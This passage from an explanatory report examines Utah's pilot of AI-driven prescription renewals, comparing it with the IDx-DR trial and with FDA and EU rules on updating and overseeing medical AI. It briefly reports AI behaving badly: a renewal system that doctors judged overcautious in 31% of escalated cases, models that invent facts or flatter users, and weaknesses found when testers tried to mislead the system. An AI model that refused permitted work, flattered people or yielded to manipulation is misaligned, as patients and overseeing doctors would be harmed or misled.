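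The office proposed tighter rules for the riskiest drugs. It suggested removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the system would ask about bleeding, stroke symptoms, new painkillers and planned operations, and would send the request to a doctor if the patient answered "yes" to any of these. Patients on these drugs would also see a doctor after about 90 days. By July the state had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). These changes came after launch and partly in response to outside criticism, so the original review had missed some hazards that doctors later considered serious.

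### Criticism and the outcome so far

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment. The state refused the next day. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the pilot was already safe because a doctor still reviewed each renewal. This defends the first phase well but does not address the later phases, which were the reason for the pilot.

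*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in a medical journal, objected that the program launched with little evidence and no plan for an independent evaluation. Fierce Healthcare reports that Utah has since started an independent review and formed a working group with the board.

Liability was another weakness. In its terms of service, Doctronic denied responsibility for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The state office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The maker of IDx-DR, by contrast, accepts liability in its contracts, which gives it a strong reason to find out about missed cases.

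About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic itself rated the disagreements between the system and doctors as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

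Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, so its record up to then is evidence about supervised automation. It shows that doctors usually accept the system's recommendations, but not what happens to patients when no doctor supervises the system.

Utah has expanded the programme anyway. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots with three more companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI). In October the state also authorised AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne, though WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must review every case.

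### An agreement rate compared with a benchmark score

Doctronic's 99.2% figure has the usual weaknesses of an average benchmark score, and its cases differ from the work the system is meant to do. It has an advantage over METR's time horizon because its cases came from real patients.

Averages are especially misleading for renewals because most requests are presumably harmless. If 95% of patients should get their renewal, a program that approved every request would be right 95% of the time but catch none of the dangerous cases. The IDx-DR trial avoided this problem by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately and recruiting extra high-risk patients. A comparable trial for renewals would include many patients who should be refused, give the graders full medical records unavailable to the AI, and set a limit in advance on the share of dangerous requests the AI may approve.

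Medical benchmarks do not provide the missing evidence for autonomous use. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), which tests whether an AI system can conduct a consultation with a simulated patient, explicitly rules out using its results to claim that a system is fit for autonomous use. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) warns that a model with a good score on a fixed test may perform much worse when it has to use tools, keep long records or carry on a consultation. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) says that test questions may have leaked into training data.

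Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that passing a medical licensing exam is no longer a meaningful standard for AI, because models can excel at exams and still invent facts, flatter users or give erratic answers in practice. He would license AI systems much as states license doctors, with common tests of competence before they start and continued monitoring afterwards. This could work better than one-off approval for a system with many uses. But the tests would need the features that made the IDx-DR trial convincing, and nobody has yet agreed on them.

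### Updating an approved device

A trial result applies to the version tested. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that Digital Diagnostics, which now makes LumineticsCore, ran at eight clinics in 2023 when it paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera. The new camera takes one image per eye instead of two and covers less of the retina, so the old results did not automatically apply.

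Repeating the full approval process for every update would discourage useful improvements. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, describes three parts:

- **The planned changes.** The maker lists specific modifications, such as retraining on images from a new camera.
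- **The protocol.** It sets out which data the maker will use, how it will retrain and test the model, what results the new version must achieve, and how users will get the update.
- **The impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how one change could affect another.

Under the plan, the maker can release an update without a new application only if the update stays within the plan and passes the tests. The device must also keep its intended use, so the maker could not use a plan to turn software that advises a doctor into software that replaces one.

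The value of such a plan depends on its tests. Suppose a maker promises that sensitivity will not fall below 85%, and the new version detects 176 of 200 cases, or 88%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 92%, so the true sensitivity could still be below the limit. If the maker reuses the same 200 cases for every update, it may also gradually fit the model to them.

In Utah's prescription renewal pilot, doctors judged the system too cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated. Adam Oskowitz, co-founder of Doctronic, then told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help patients whose requests were harmless, but it could also let through some requests that the system now stops. The agreement requires the state's written approval for changes to the proposal, and the proposal provides for regular updates. The proposal does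 not specify how many dangerous approvals a retuned system may make before the company has to undo the change. TechTarget reports a related concern from Michelle Mello of Stanford University, that vendors can change a system substantially after adoption with less scrutiny than it first received.

### Where the FDA and the EU stand

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, nearly all for narrow tasks such as reading one type of scan. In July 2026 it said it had not authorised any AI chatbot. Bressman argues that Doctronic's system meets the FDA's own definition of a device. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) also examines the FDA's role in the pilot. The agency has so far not intervened, so Doctronic's system has reached patients without the kind of trial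 that IDx-DR had to pass, even though it makes a wider range of decisions than IDx-DR.

Medical devices that use AI must meet the European Union's existing device rules, under which an independent body reviews all but the lowest-risk products. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need such a review. Makers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Like the FDA, the Act allows changes that the maker defined at the first assessment.

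These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards were not ready. A month later it also proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. The outcome matters for unsupervised control because one of these duties is human oversight. The Act ties the amount of oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and context, which could allow a device like IDx-DR, whose positive results go to a specialist. A system that renewed prescriptions for blood thinners with no doctor involved would be much harder to reconcile with that duty.
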